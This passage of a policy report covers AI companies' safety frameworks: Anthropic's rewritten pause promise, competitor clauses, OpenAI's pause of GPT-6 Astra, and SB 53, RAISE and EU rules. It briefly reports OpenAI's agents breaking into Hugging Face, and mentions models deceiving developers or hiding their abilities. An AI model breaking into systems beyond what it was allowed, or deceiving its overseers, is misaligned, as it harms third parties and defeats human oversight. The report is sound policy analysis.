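OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Automation can save time on tests that a company has run before, but it is less useful for finding abilities nobody expected. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some dangerous abilities were found only two months into testing. METR noted that it had tested OpenAI's o3 model in a relatively short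 time before the model's release that month.

Shorter tests made OpenAI's commitments to the White House and in Seoul less valuable, but did not by themselves break them, because the company had never promised a minimum number of weeks of testing.

Press accounts blamed different rivals for OpenAI's shorter testing. TechBriefly's *OpenAI rushes AI testing, raises safety concerns* (2025) singled out DeepSeek and other makers of open-weight models, while City AM listed Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. TechBriefly was summarising other people's reporting, so its explanation is weak evidence, and the timing also counts against it. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed its tests of GPT-4o into a single week that May, and that staff had been invited to the launch party before the tests were finished. OpenAI said it had not cut corners. If the report is right, most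 of the fall from six months to a few days happened at least eight months before R1.

R1 had a clearer effect on OpenAI's policy towards open weights. Altman said at the end of January 2025 that the company had been "on the wrong side of history" on the question, and in August it released its first open-weight language models since 2019. But in July, despite pressure from DeepSeek on this kind of product, OpenAI had postponed the release to run more safety tests.

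### The same questions about ChatGPT

The evidence that ChatGPT caused what followed it is stronger than the evidence for DeepSeek-R1. Google sped up within weeks of ChatGPT's release, and the people involved said at the time that ChatGPT was the reason. Microsoft was already hurrying before the release, but there is no publicly known Google plan from before November 2022 that would explain why Google sped up.

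Governments also had fewer AI policies under way when ChatGPT was released than when R1 was. The EU had proposed its AI Act in 2021, and the United States had restricted chip exports to China in October 2022. Most other measures came after ChatGPT, including the White House commitments, Biden's executive order, the Bletchley summit and China's rules for public chatbots, all in 2023. Governments that agreed on little else all paid more attention to AI's dangers that year, which suggests that ChatGPT was a common cause, though GPT-4 and the pause letter also contributed.

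Two cases are too few to show that a shock from an American company leads to safety rules while a shock from a Chinese one leads to a race, and DeepSeek-R1's release coincided with a change of president. The Biden administration was already thinking about the race as well. In its last weeks it was tightening chip controls and trying to speed up the building of data centres. If the Democrats had won the election, they would probably have tightened the controls further in response to R1 and kept the reporting rule.

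A later shock helps to separate the two explanations. In 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos showed that a model could be very good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Trump then asked companies to let the government examine their strongest models before release, even though he was still competing with China. CIO Dive called this a "striking about-face" and attributed it to Mythos. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) noted that some tasks in the new order resembled those in the Biden order Trump had revoked. Fear of China had evidently not ruled out safety measures permanently. But the reversal was incomplete, because participation was voluntary, whereas Biden had required companies to report. In October 2026 the Associated Press, in a report carried by KSL, judged the country "further from governing AI systems than it was a few years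 ago".

Without R1, Trump would almost certainly still have revoked Biden's order and made "dominance" his policy, and France would still have held a summit about action. OpenAI would probably have asked for the same relief from state laws and cited a different example to support its request. Its release dates in early 2025 and its return to open weights might well have been different.

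## How did companies rewrite their promises to pause?

In 2023, Anthropic and OpenAI each promised to hold back any model that was too dangerous for their safeguards, whatever other companies did. Both later added clauses that could let them relax their safeguards in response to competitors, Anthropic in October 2024 and OpenAI in April 2025. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. But its 2026 policy gives it less room than the 2025 one did to lower its protections if a rival releases a model that helps people make known biological weapons.

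### Anthropic's promise of 2023

Anthropic (2023) made its promise in version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 19 September 2023. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Anthropic placed its best model, Claude 2, at ASL-2, the level for models that show early signs of dangerous abilities but are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of a catastrophic attack, or if it completed half of a set of tasks involving surviving and copying itself without human help.

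Each level required stronger safeguards than the last, and Anthropic committed to pausing if its models got ahead of them. The procedure worked like this:

1. Anthropic would test a model for signs of the next level every three months, and every time its "effective compute" grew fourfold. Effective compute is a measure of computing power that also counts improvements in training methods.
2. It would set the tests to trigger early, leaving a margin of about sixfold growth before the real danger point. It could then complete a fourfold step without overshooting.
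3. If a test triggered and the stronger security was not ready, Anthropic would pause training and check whether the test had been too cautious.
4. If the model really was close to the next level, training would stay paused until Anthropic had defined that level and put its security measures in place.
5. If the model had already passed the level, Anthropic would lock away the weights and consider deleting them.

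Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, and to define ASL-4 before it trained any model at ASL-3.

Anthropic had measured a model's danger against what people could do without advanced AI. Saying it wanted to avoid a "race to the bottom", it had ruled out lowering a model's safety level just because other companies' language models were equally dangerous. It allowed one exception, for an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. An ordinary competitor with poor safeguards would not have qualified. If AI would help defend against such an emergency, Anthropic could imagine "a substantial loosening of these restrictions", but only after consulting governments and, as far as possible, explaining itself in public.

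### A broader exception

After a year, Anthropic reviewed its own compliance and reported a few lapses. It had finished one round of tests three days late. Some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities, and in one area Anthropic had not designed the tests to provide the sixfold margin. It judged that the lapses posed minimal risk. It then extended the interval between tests from three months to six, arguing that the old schedule had led to hurried tests. It also removed the fixed margin, arguing that nobody could yet calculate one reliably.

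Both changes are defensible, and few companies publish their own failures. But when Anthropic failed to follow its rules, it responded partly by relaxing them, which it could do because it had written them.

Anthropic made these changes in version 2.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 15 October 2024. That version repeated the commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm unless adequate safeguards are in place. It also broadened the exception for rivals, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research centre GovAI.

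Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, has a new competitor clause in a footnote. If another developer passes, or is about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards, and this poses a serious risk to the world, Anthropic might lower its own required safeguards because "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". It would then have to acknowledge the overall danger from AI, including its own models, and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate.

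This exception was much easier to use than the 2023 one. No catastrophe had to be imminent, the other developer did not have to be a rogue state, and Anthropic did not have to consult any government first. R1 cannot have prompted the clause, because DeepSeek released it three months later. METR had suggested clauses of this kind in September 2023, when it first proposed responsible scaling policies. It worried that cautious companies would slow down while reckless ones carried on.

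Anthropic made two more changes shortly before it first used ASL-3 safeguards, in May 2025:

- In March, it gave up the promise to define the tests for each new level before building models at the level below. It had by then added thresholds beyond ASL-3, such as a model that could substantially help a state's weapons programme, but had not worked out the safeguards they would require. It said that dangerous abilities did not come neatly grouped in levels.
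- On 14 May, it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer had to stop theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that an attacker was more likely to get help with a weapon by tricking the public model than by stealing it, and that few employees could steal it anyway.

Anthropic recorded both changes in a public log. The 2025 policy still required the company to pause training if a new model needed ASL-3 security that was not ready, and in extreme cases to withdraw a model or delete its weights. But Anthropic no longer promised to plan its finances for a pause. It said instead that it would "set expectations with internal stakeholders" that pauses might happen.

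### Version 3.0

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced its whole *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) with version 3.0, which separated what the company would do regardless of its rivals from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic no longer promised to pause if it could not keep risks at an acceptable level, and said it could not commit to following the industry-wide recommendations on its own. As a result, its written policy fell short of the promise it had made in Seoul not to develop or deploy a model that was too dangerous.

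Apart from the pause, the main promise Anthropic dropped concerned security. Its 2025 policy would have required protection against theft by foreign states for any model that dramatically sped up AI research. Version 3.0 made this a recommendation to the industry, described as roughly Security Level 4 on the research organisation RAND's five-level scale. Anthropic's own plan for such a model included research into better security, close monitoring of its AI development and regular testing of the model's behaviour, but no promise to reach Level 4.

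Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and added two kinds of document. It would publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its public models and any internal models that posed significantly greater risks. Each report would estimate the overall risk and explain why the benefits of going ahead justified that risk. Anthropic would also maintain a Frontier Safety Roadmap of goals for improving safety, which it described as public targets rather than "hard commitments".

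If Anthropic relied heavily on the argument that rivals' models were already dangerous, it would need approval from its board and from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that it consults on changes to the policy. It would also have to publish what it knew about its competitors' safeguards and what it had done to seek regulation. These procedures are stricter than those in the 2025 footnote, but outside reviewers would have to examine a report only if it covered a model capable of greatly speeding up AI research and Anthropic had removed important information from the public version.

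Anthropic removed one threshold just as its models were getting close to it. On 10 February, the company said that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold for automating the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, but that ruling this out with confidence was becoming "increasingly difficult". Two weeks later, Anthropic removed that threshold in version 3.0 of its policy and kept only a much higher one. Passing the old threshold would not have forced a pause as long as ASL-3 security was in place, but Anthropic would have had to publish a case that it had reduced the risks from a model with harmful goals to acceptable levels. It had already started writing similar reports voluntarily.

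Anthropic had amended its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) four times by 8 July 2026, when version 3.4 took effect, but none of the amendments brought back the promise to pause. In April the company clarified that it remained free to pause even when the policy did not require it to, and gave the trust the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. In July it stopped promising to show complete Risk Reports to all staff with ordinary clearance, and promised instead to show them to at least 200 employees.

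Anthropic still promises to delay its most capable models in two situations. If it has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon match such a model, it will wait until it has a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every relevant competitor can already make that argument, it will wait until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs. Neither promise applies if even one competitor at the frontier can't make that argument.

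### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, about a year after releasing ChatGPT. Under the framework, OpenAI rated models as low, medium, high or critical risk in four areas, including cybersecurity and biological weapons. It promised not to release a model whose risk was still high or critical after safeguards were added, and to stop developing one whose risk was still critical. The framework made no exception to these promises for a rival's behaviour.

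In April 2025, OpenAI simplified the risk scale in its Preparedness Framework and added a clause about competitors. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes two thresholds. A model with High capability could make existing routes to severe harm more dangerous, and needs adequate safeguards before release. A model with Critical capability could open up new routes to severe harm, and needs safeguards during development as well. OpenAI also stopped using the framework to address the risk that models would manipulate people's opinions, and said it would handle that risk through other policies.

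If another leading developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "may adjust" its own requirements. It set four conditions:

- It must first rigorously confirm that the risks have really changed.
- It must publicly acknowledge that it is making an adjustment.
- It must judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It must keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

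DeepSeek-R1 may have influenced OpenAI's clause, which appeared less than three months after the model's release. OpenAI was already telling the government by then that America's lead was narrowing. But its announcement named no competitor, and Anthropic had adopted a similar clause half a year earlier.

Google DeepMind never made as firm a promise. In the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework, in May 2024, it said that if a model came close to a dangerous threshold before safeguards were ready, the company would stop development or release, or take other precautions. In the second version, on 4 February 2025, it added that its adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. This was broader than a competitor clause because it covered the measures in general and applied even if no rival had done anything dangerous. A third version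 that September added a threshold for models that could manipulate people on a large scale and extended safety reviews to some models that Google used only internally.

Meta had taken competitors into account from the start, because the "uniquely enable" test in its February 2025 framework depended on what rivals' models could already do.

### If a rival releases a dangerous model

Suppose a competitor releases, without safeguards, a model that gives people with a basic science degree significant help in making a known biological weapon. Each of the four companies has a model with the same ability almost ready. The table shows how far the competitor's release would let each company lower its own protections.

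| Policy | Could the company lower its safeguards? | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | No | Only an extreme emergency would count |
| Anthropic, 2024–25 | Yes | Admit the overall risk and press the US government to regulate |
| Anthropic, 2026 | No | Protections must stay at least as strong as ASL-3 |
| OpenAI, 2023 | No | The remaining risk must be medium or lower before release |
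| OpenAI, 2025 | Yes | The four conditions in its competitor clause |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Possibly | Google did not specify any |
| Meta, 2025 | Arguably | Its model must no longer be uniquely dangerous |

OpenAI's clause is stricter than Anthropic's was in 2025, because Anthropic set no minimum for its safeguards. But OpenAI's minimum depends on the rival's safeguards. If the rival has none, almost any safeguards would be more protective, so the main constraint would be the condition about overall risk. OpenAI could meet that condition by arguing that anyone who wants help with a weapon can already get it elsewhere. That argument would be weaker if OpenAI's model were easier to use or had far more users, because it would then reach people the rival's model did not.

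Under the 2026 policy, Anthropic says it will maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections for this kind of risk, whatever others do. Its commitments change if the rival's model can help a well-funded team invent a new weapon whose consequences would be at least as bad as those of COVID-19. Anthropic thinks the whole industry should then have stronger safeguards, probably including security at around RAND's Level 4. But it commits only to applying ASL-3-strength protections to more uses of the model and advising governments about the threat. It could therefore release a model with weaker safeguards than it recommends for the industry, as long as it explained this in a Risk Report.

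Williams and Freund also point out that Anthropic no longer says whether it would pause if it failed to maintain even the protections it has promised unconditionally.

### The argument about collective action

Anthropic defended the rewrite by arguing that the public's safety depends on what all developers do. It wrote in version 3.0 that if one company stops while others continue with weak safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The company that stopped would also lose its ability to do safety research on the best models and to influence policy.

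An example with invented numbers illustrates the argument. Three companies each contribute 4 points of risk, for a total of 12. One of them pauses, which removes its 4 points. The other two gain its customers and engineers but lose the benefit of its safety research, and their combined risk rises from 8 points to 13, slightly more than the total before the pause. If their risk had risen only to 10, the pause would have helped. A company that pauses alone reduces total risk only if it removes more risk than its rivals add.

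If all three companies pause, their total falls to zero. They therefore face a collective action problem, in which each can be right not to pause alone even though all of them would be safer if they paused together.

The argument doesn't establish how large the increase would be, and Anthropic gave no estimate. The size depends heavily on the length of the pause. Rivals can gain little from an 11-day stop like OpenAI's in September 2026, but could gain a lot from one lasting years. It also depends on the company's own share, which grows as its models become more dangerous. A company that uses the argument also has a large financial interest in the conclusion, and each company can easily believe that it is the responsible one whose absence would do the most harm.

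In a post accompanying version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen", but explained that it changed the policy early because it thought the old one was already causing problems. It had expected a model to clearly cross a threshold, which would give the company evidence to persuade others to act. Instead, its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer show that the risk was low, but the results did not show that it was high. A long laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended.

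Anthropic also wrote that governments had turned towards competitiveness and growth, and that talk of safety had made little progress in Washington. It doubted that it could meet the highest security standards alone. RAND considered Level 5 security "currently not possible" and thought it would probably require help from national security agencies.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0 at Anthropic, also argued that if admitting a model is dangerous triggers a ruinous pause, staff will feel pressure to conclude that it is safe. Removing that penalty should make it easier to describe the risk honestly. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that it had difficulty ruling out that a model had crossed its research threshold, which makes this concern credible. The same concern is also a reason to have someone outside the company decide when a model has crossed a threshold, but Anthropic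 still makes that decision itself.

Karnofsky thought pausing alone in the current climate would make Anthropic look alarmist and encourage its competitors. He accepted that pausing alone might be right in some future circumstances, but did not think anyone could define those circumstances well enough in advance to make a binding promise.

### What critics said

Critics in the AI safety community most often complained about trust. They said that Anthropic employees had repeatedly described the policy as binding, and that people had made career decisions because of it. They argued that if Anthropic could change the conditions whenever they became inconvenient, it had never really committed to anything. Karnofsky replied that he had seen few specific examples of promises that people had relied on, and that everyone should have expected a new kind of policy to change a lot. He said a voluntary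 pause had never been a central aim of such policies, and wished the first version had not given such a strong impression of a unilateral commitment.

The 2023 text supports the critics. Anthropic wrote in several places that it committed to pausing, and it explicitly refused to use rivals' models as an excuse. Until October 2024, the only exception was for an emergency that might never happen, so Williams and Freund are too generous when they say the escape clause always made the commitment conditional. Their description is accurate after that, when anyone who read the footnote could see that Anthropic might not pause if a competitor was equally dangerous.

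Another objection was that a company is cautious only if it behaves cautiously, so a careful developer that matches the speed of a careless one to keep its influence becomes less careful, and its influence is worth less. Some critics also thought that Anthropic treated political will as something it could only wait for, when its leaders could have helped create it by openly calling for a pause. This criticism is weaker now than it was in February, because Amodei has since asked Congress for powers to block training and releases.

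Stuart Russell rejects judging safety by comparison with competitors. In December 2025, he said he wanted proof that companies could keep the yearly risk of losing control of AI to one in a hundred million, in line with the standard for nuclear reactors. By that standard, a company has no right to release a model that adds even a little to an unacceptable danger. This may well be the right standard for a regulator that can apply it to every company. But Anthropic's question is what one company should do when no such regulator exists, and Russell's standard answers that only if adding to the danger is wrong even when it doesn't change the outcome.

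### GovAI's mixed verdict

Williams and Freund first viewed version 3.0 negatively but became more positive as they studied it. They think Anthropic had three options. It could keep the promise and pause, which would mean falling behind. It could keep the promise and then use the escape clause, which would tempt it to understate the danger it was adding. Or it could drop the promise openly and offer something else. They prefer the third option because they think honesty about constraints is better than a commitment nobody will follow.

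They value the Risk Reports in particular, because no other leading company explained in a structured way why it was going ahead with a model, or covered models that it used only internally. But they expect the change to make Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would alarm the public and perhaps governments, while a report in which Anthropic admits to a high risk and then justifies the release will probably not have the same effect. They also worry that other companies will use Anthropic's example to weaken their own promises without becoming more open.

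Their most useful observation is that Anthropic changed its starting point. Under the old policy, it began with strong safeguards and could lower them if rivals did not have similar ones. Under the new one, it begins with weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. With perfect information, the two policies might often lead to the same result. But Anthropic says that in many cases it will not know enough about its competitors to tell whether those conditions are met. It will then often keep the weaker safeguards it started with.

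Williams and Freund think Anthropic could have promised more without risking its competitive position, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or a board vote before it releases any model above a certain level of ability. These suggestions are persuasive because they do not depend on what other companies do. The collective action problem can explain why Anthropic would not promise to stop, but not why it avoided a binding minimum for its own safety work.

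### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute published a new edition of its AI Safety Index in July 2026. The institute collects evidence from public documents and companies' answers to its questions, and a panel of independent experts then gives each company letter grades. The grades cover safety frameworks as well as matters such as governance, openness and plans for controlling very advanced AI.

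Anthropic ranked first overall, less than five months after giving up its promise to pause, but it did not meet a standard that the reviewers considered safe. No company, including Anthropic, scored above a C- for its handling of existential risks.

The institute organised the 2023 pause letter and wants companies to slow down, which may have affected the questions it asked and how high it set its standards. This possible bias casts more doubt on the low grades than on the ranking, since the institute put Anthropic first even though the company had dropped its promise. The grades are also expert opinions about many different practices, and cannot show whether any company would stop training a dangerous model.

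### Has a framework ever stopped work?

Anthropic first activated its stronger ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It had not established that the model could significantly help someone make a biological weapon, but it could no longer rule this out, and its policy required it to treat the model as if it had crossed the threshold. The safeguards included classifiers, which are separate AI systems that check users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous material.

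There is no public evidence that the policy stopped Anthropic's training or delayed this release, but it did influence what the company built. Anthropic says it developed increasingly accurate classifiers to comply, and Karnofsky believes the model would otherwise have been easier to trick. He said different teams had to change the company's products, handle complaints about wrongly blocked requests and make sure that partners used the same protections. Both accounts come from people with an interest in showing that the policy worked, but they are specific and plausible, and they suggest that the prospect of having to hold back a model can make a company prepare its safeguards in time.

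OpenAI's decision in August 2026 is the clearest known case of a company stopping work because of its framework. On 7 August, Reuters reported that OpenAI could not rule out that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. The company paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its strengthened controls. OpenAI's 2025 framework required adequate safeguards for a model at that level even during development, and the company acted before it was sure Astra had reached that level.

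The framework may not be the only reason OpenAI tightened its controls. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face the month before, which gave the company a strong reason to do so anyway. Axios reported later in August that OpenAI planned to rewrite its safety rules because of that attack. At the start of September, OpenAI confirmed that Astra was its first model at the Critical level, and began releasing it two days later with restrictions on its most powerful cyber abilities. This is consistent with the framework, which required OpenAI to stop only until it judged its safeguards good enough. But OpenAI's leaders made that judgment themselves, with only advice from an internal safety group.

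No company is publicly known to have used a competitor clause to lower its safeguards. Companies can also pause without a written promise to do so. In November 2026, nine months after dropping its promise to pause, Anthropic delayed training its next flagship model, though no such promise in its current policy required the delay.

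## Have commitments that became law fared better?

Anthropic could drop its promise to pause because no law required it to keep it. Laws now overlap with parts of the companies' frameworks. The European Union has required developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce severe risks since August 2025, and California has required them to publish a safety framework and follow it since January 2026. A developer that ignored these duties, the way eight signatories ignored the Seoul deadline, would be breaking the law. But developers can still rewrite their frameworks, and by early December 2026 no regulator was publicly known to have fined one under either law.

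### What California made compulsory

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed the stricter SB 1047. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025). Legislators noted in the law's findings that the major developers had already made safety frameworks a best practice, but that some were telling the public too little (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Williams and Freund agree that the companies' own frameworks became a foundation for regulation in California, New York and Europe.

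SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, the same threshold as in Biden's executive order, except that later fine-tuning counts towards the total. Most of the duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million:

- **Frameworks.** A developer must write a framework, publish it and comply with it. The framework has to describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment, theft of weights and the dangers of models it uses only internally.
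- **Release reports.** On or before the day it releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and how far outsiders took part.
- **Internal models.** It must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses itself.
- **Incidents.** It must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.
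- **Whistleblowers.** It may not punish staff who work on these risks for reporting a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. It must also give them an anonymous internal channel and send them monthly updates on what it has done about their report.

The first four have clear counterparts in the White House and Seoul promises. Whistleblower protection had less precedent in voluntary commitments. The new protection covers only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing" critical safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who notices a problem has to rely on California's older whistleblower law.

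SB 53's rule on release reports improves on the Seoul commitments because it sets a deadline. Google would have struggled to justify its late model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro under this rule. The law exempts models that a company shares mainly so that others can help develop or evaluate them, but a free release to the general public would be hard to fit into that exception.

If a large developer breaks these rules, including by failing to comply with "its own frontier AI framework", California's attorney general can sue it for up to $1 million per violation. One fine is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company in this group. For the largest, the embarrassment of a public lawsuit probably matters more than the money.

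### How much freedom the company keeps

Under SB 53, a company can change its framework at any time. If the change is material, the company must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Neither the change nor the justification needs state approval.

SB 53 also sets no minimum level of safety. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. This definition determines which risks a company has to write about, but it doesn't limit how much risk the company may take. A framework with weak safeguards can comply if it covers all ten subjects.

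The law makes no exception for a company whose rivals are careless. Its definition of catastrophic risk is a little stricter than Meta's "uniquely enable" test. A developer can disregard dangerous information only if it is already publicly available "from a source other than a foundation model", so it can't disregard instructions for a weapon just because a rival's chatbot also gives them out. However, a company can write a competitor clause into its own framework, as OpenAI did, and using that clause would then comply with the framework.

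*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, defends this light approach as a way to gather evidence. Regulating too early may entrench rules that don't work, while waiting may leave the public exposed. California therefore lets companies design their own precautions and gives the state some means of checking what they claim. Those means are the less developed part of the approach, and the report recommends that California strengthen its capacity to evaluate models and make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

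### A company deletes its promise to pause

Suppose Tern, the hypothetical company from the start of this report, is a large developer under SB 53. In its framework, Tern promises to pause training if a model can help a novice make a biological weapon and the required safeguards are not ready.

On 1 March, Tern's tests show that a new model has this ability, but the safeguards need two more months. If Tern keeps training, it breaks its own framework, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

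Now suppose Tern's managers foresaw the problem and deleted the promise on 20 February. They have until 22 March to publish the new framework and a justification, such as fear that less careful rivals would overtake them. Training can lawfully continue on 1 March, although the public may still believe that the pause applies. If Tern's spokesman says before the new framework is published that the company would stop at this threshold, he is probably making the kind of false or misleading statement that SB 53 forbids.

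Tern can still drop the promise as easily as it could before the law, but it now has to revise the promise before breaking it, and it can't keep the change secret for long. It also has to give a reason, which employees, journalists and customers can attack.

Anthropic's case is more complicated because it has two documents. In December 2025 it published a Frontier Compliance Framework, which it describes as its framework for SB 53 and other regulations, and said its Responsible Scaling Policy "remains our voluntary safety policy". In February 2026, less than eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic dropped the voluntary policy's promise to pause. It did not treat that policy as the one the law required it to follow, though it published its reasons for the change anyway. California might disagree, because SB 53 defines a framework broadly as documented protocols for managing catastrophic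 risks. If companies can keep their more ambitious promises in a separate document, the law will mainly protect the modest ones.

### New York and Illinois

The version of the RAISE Act that New York legislators passed in June 2025 came close to setting a minimum level of safety. It would have banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after legislators agreed to amendments that removed the ban and brought the bill closer to California's law.

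New York's amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, and creates an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee them. Penalties rise to $3 million for repeat violations. On the main points, though, New York follows California. A company must keep to its own framework but may rewrite it if it explains why, and the act neither sets a minimum level of safety nor excuses a company because of what its rivals do.

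Illinois followed with SB 315. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three states' laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, OpenAI supported the New York and Illinois laws, which have stronger requirements than California's SB 53. It supported SB 53 only after Newsom signed it.

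### Europe's duties and the Code of Practice

The European Union goes further because its regulator can judge whether a company's precautions are good enough. European lawmakers wrote most of the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models after ChatGPT's release. All providers of these models must document them and have a copyright policy. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, assess and mitigate severe risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Act presumes systemic risk if training a model took more than 10^25 computing operations. This threshold is a tenth of California's, but R1 would probably still have fallen below it.

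The Act describes these duties in a few lines. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025, explains in detail how a company can meet them. The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing is voluntary, but a company that does not sign still has the same duties and must show another way of complying.

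Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole Code in summer 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. No leading Chinese developer was among the first signatories.

The safety chapter includes the conditional pause that companies promised in Seoul. A signatory sets criteria for acceptable risk in its framework, and goes ahead with developing or releasing a model only if the risk meets them. It may revise the framework, but it must record what changed and why, and send the new version to the Commission's AI Office within five business days. The public may see only a summary of the framework. Mistral never published the framework it promised in Seoul, but by signing the chapter it accepted a duty to write one for any model with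 systemic risk.

Companies write their own criteria under the Code too, so it sets no common numerical limit. But the Commission can reject a company's judgment. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand information, evaluate models, require a company to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw a model from the European market. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

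No fine or forced withdrawal of a general-purpose model was publicly known by early December, four months after the Commission's powers to impose them began. That is too short a time to conclude that the Commission is unwilling to use these powers, since a serious investigation could easily take longer. Providers also have until August 2027 to bring models released before 2 August 2025 into compliance.

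The table compares the three laws on the points that matter most for a promise under competitive pressure.

| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| May a company rewrite its framework? | Yes, if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days | Yes, on similar terms | Yes, but signatories of the Code must send the change and their reasons to the AI Office |
| Is there a minimum level of safety? | No | No | No fixed level, but the Commission can require more protection |
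| Does a rival's conduct excuse anything? | Not in the law, though a framework can include an exception | Same as California | Not in the Act, and the Commission can reject a company's reasoning |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million |

### Complaints under SB 53

The Midas Project, which had graded the Seoul frameworks, accused OpenAI in February 2026 of breaking its own framework by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as having reached its High threshold for cybersecurity. According to Fortune (2026), the group argued that at that level the framework required safeguards against the model itself misbehaving, for example by deceiving people or hiding its abilities, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place.

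OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework. It admitted that the wording was "ambiguous" but pointed to the safety report it had released with the model, where it said that the extra safeguards were necessary only if a model had both high cyber ability and the ability to act independently over long periods. OpenAI may have always meant this, but it clarified the promise in the same report that justified the release, when a narrower meaning was to its advantage.

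SB 53 only partly supports this defence. A company is not liable for a misleading statement about its compliance if it made the statement in good faith and on reasonable grounds, but it can still be liable for failing to comply. A court could therefore excuse OpenAI for saying that it had followed its framework and still penalise it for not doing so. The case would depend on how the court read the framework, so companies now have a reason to write theirs vaguely.

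A second complaint from the Midas Project is easier to check. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reported on 14 September that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to for GPT-6 Astra, including one on loss of control. OpenAI had started releasing Astra 11 days earlier, and SB 53 requires summaries of such assessments by the day of release. A system card can satisfy that requirement, so the complaint depends on whether OpenAI's published documents contained the assessments its framework called for.

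Only the attorney general can sue for penalties under SB 53, and he is not publicly known to have done so over either complaint.

### California sues over Hugging Face

The most serious incident of 2026 came in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Politico reported that the attack fell outside SB 53's disclosure and enforcement rules, according to The Next Web. Nobody had died or been injured, and the damage was not known to be anywhere near $1 billion. SB 53 does count some cases of a model deceiving its developer as critical incidents even if nobody is hurt, but only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk. OpenAI disclosed the attack although SB 53 did not require it to.

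Other states turned to general laws. In a letter of 4 August, released by the Iowa Attorney General (2026), several attorneys general complained that OpenAI had failed to confirm that its testing environment was actually isolated. They argued that the company might have broken consumer protection and data privacy laws, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

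California opened an investigation that month and subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September. On 16 November, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the company and the non-profit foundation that controls it. A year earlier, when he allowed OpenAI to reorganise its business, he had said in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that his office had secured concessions to ensure "safety will be prioritized".

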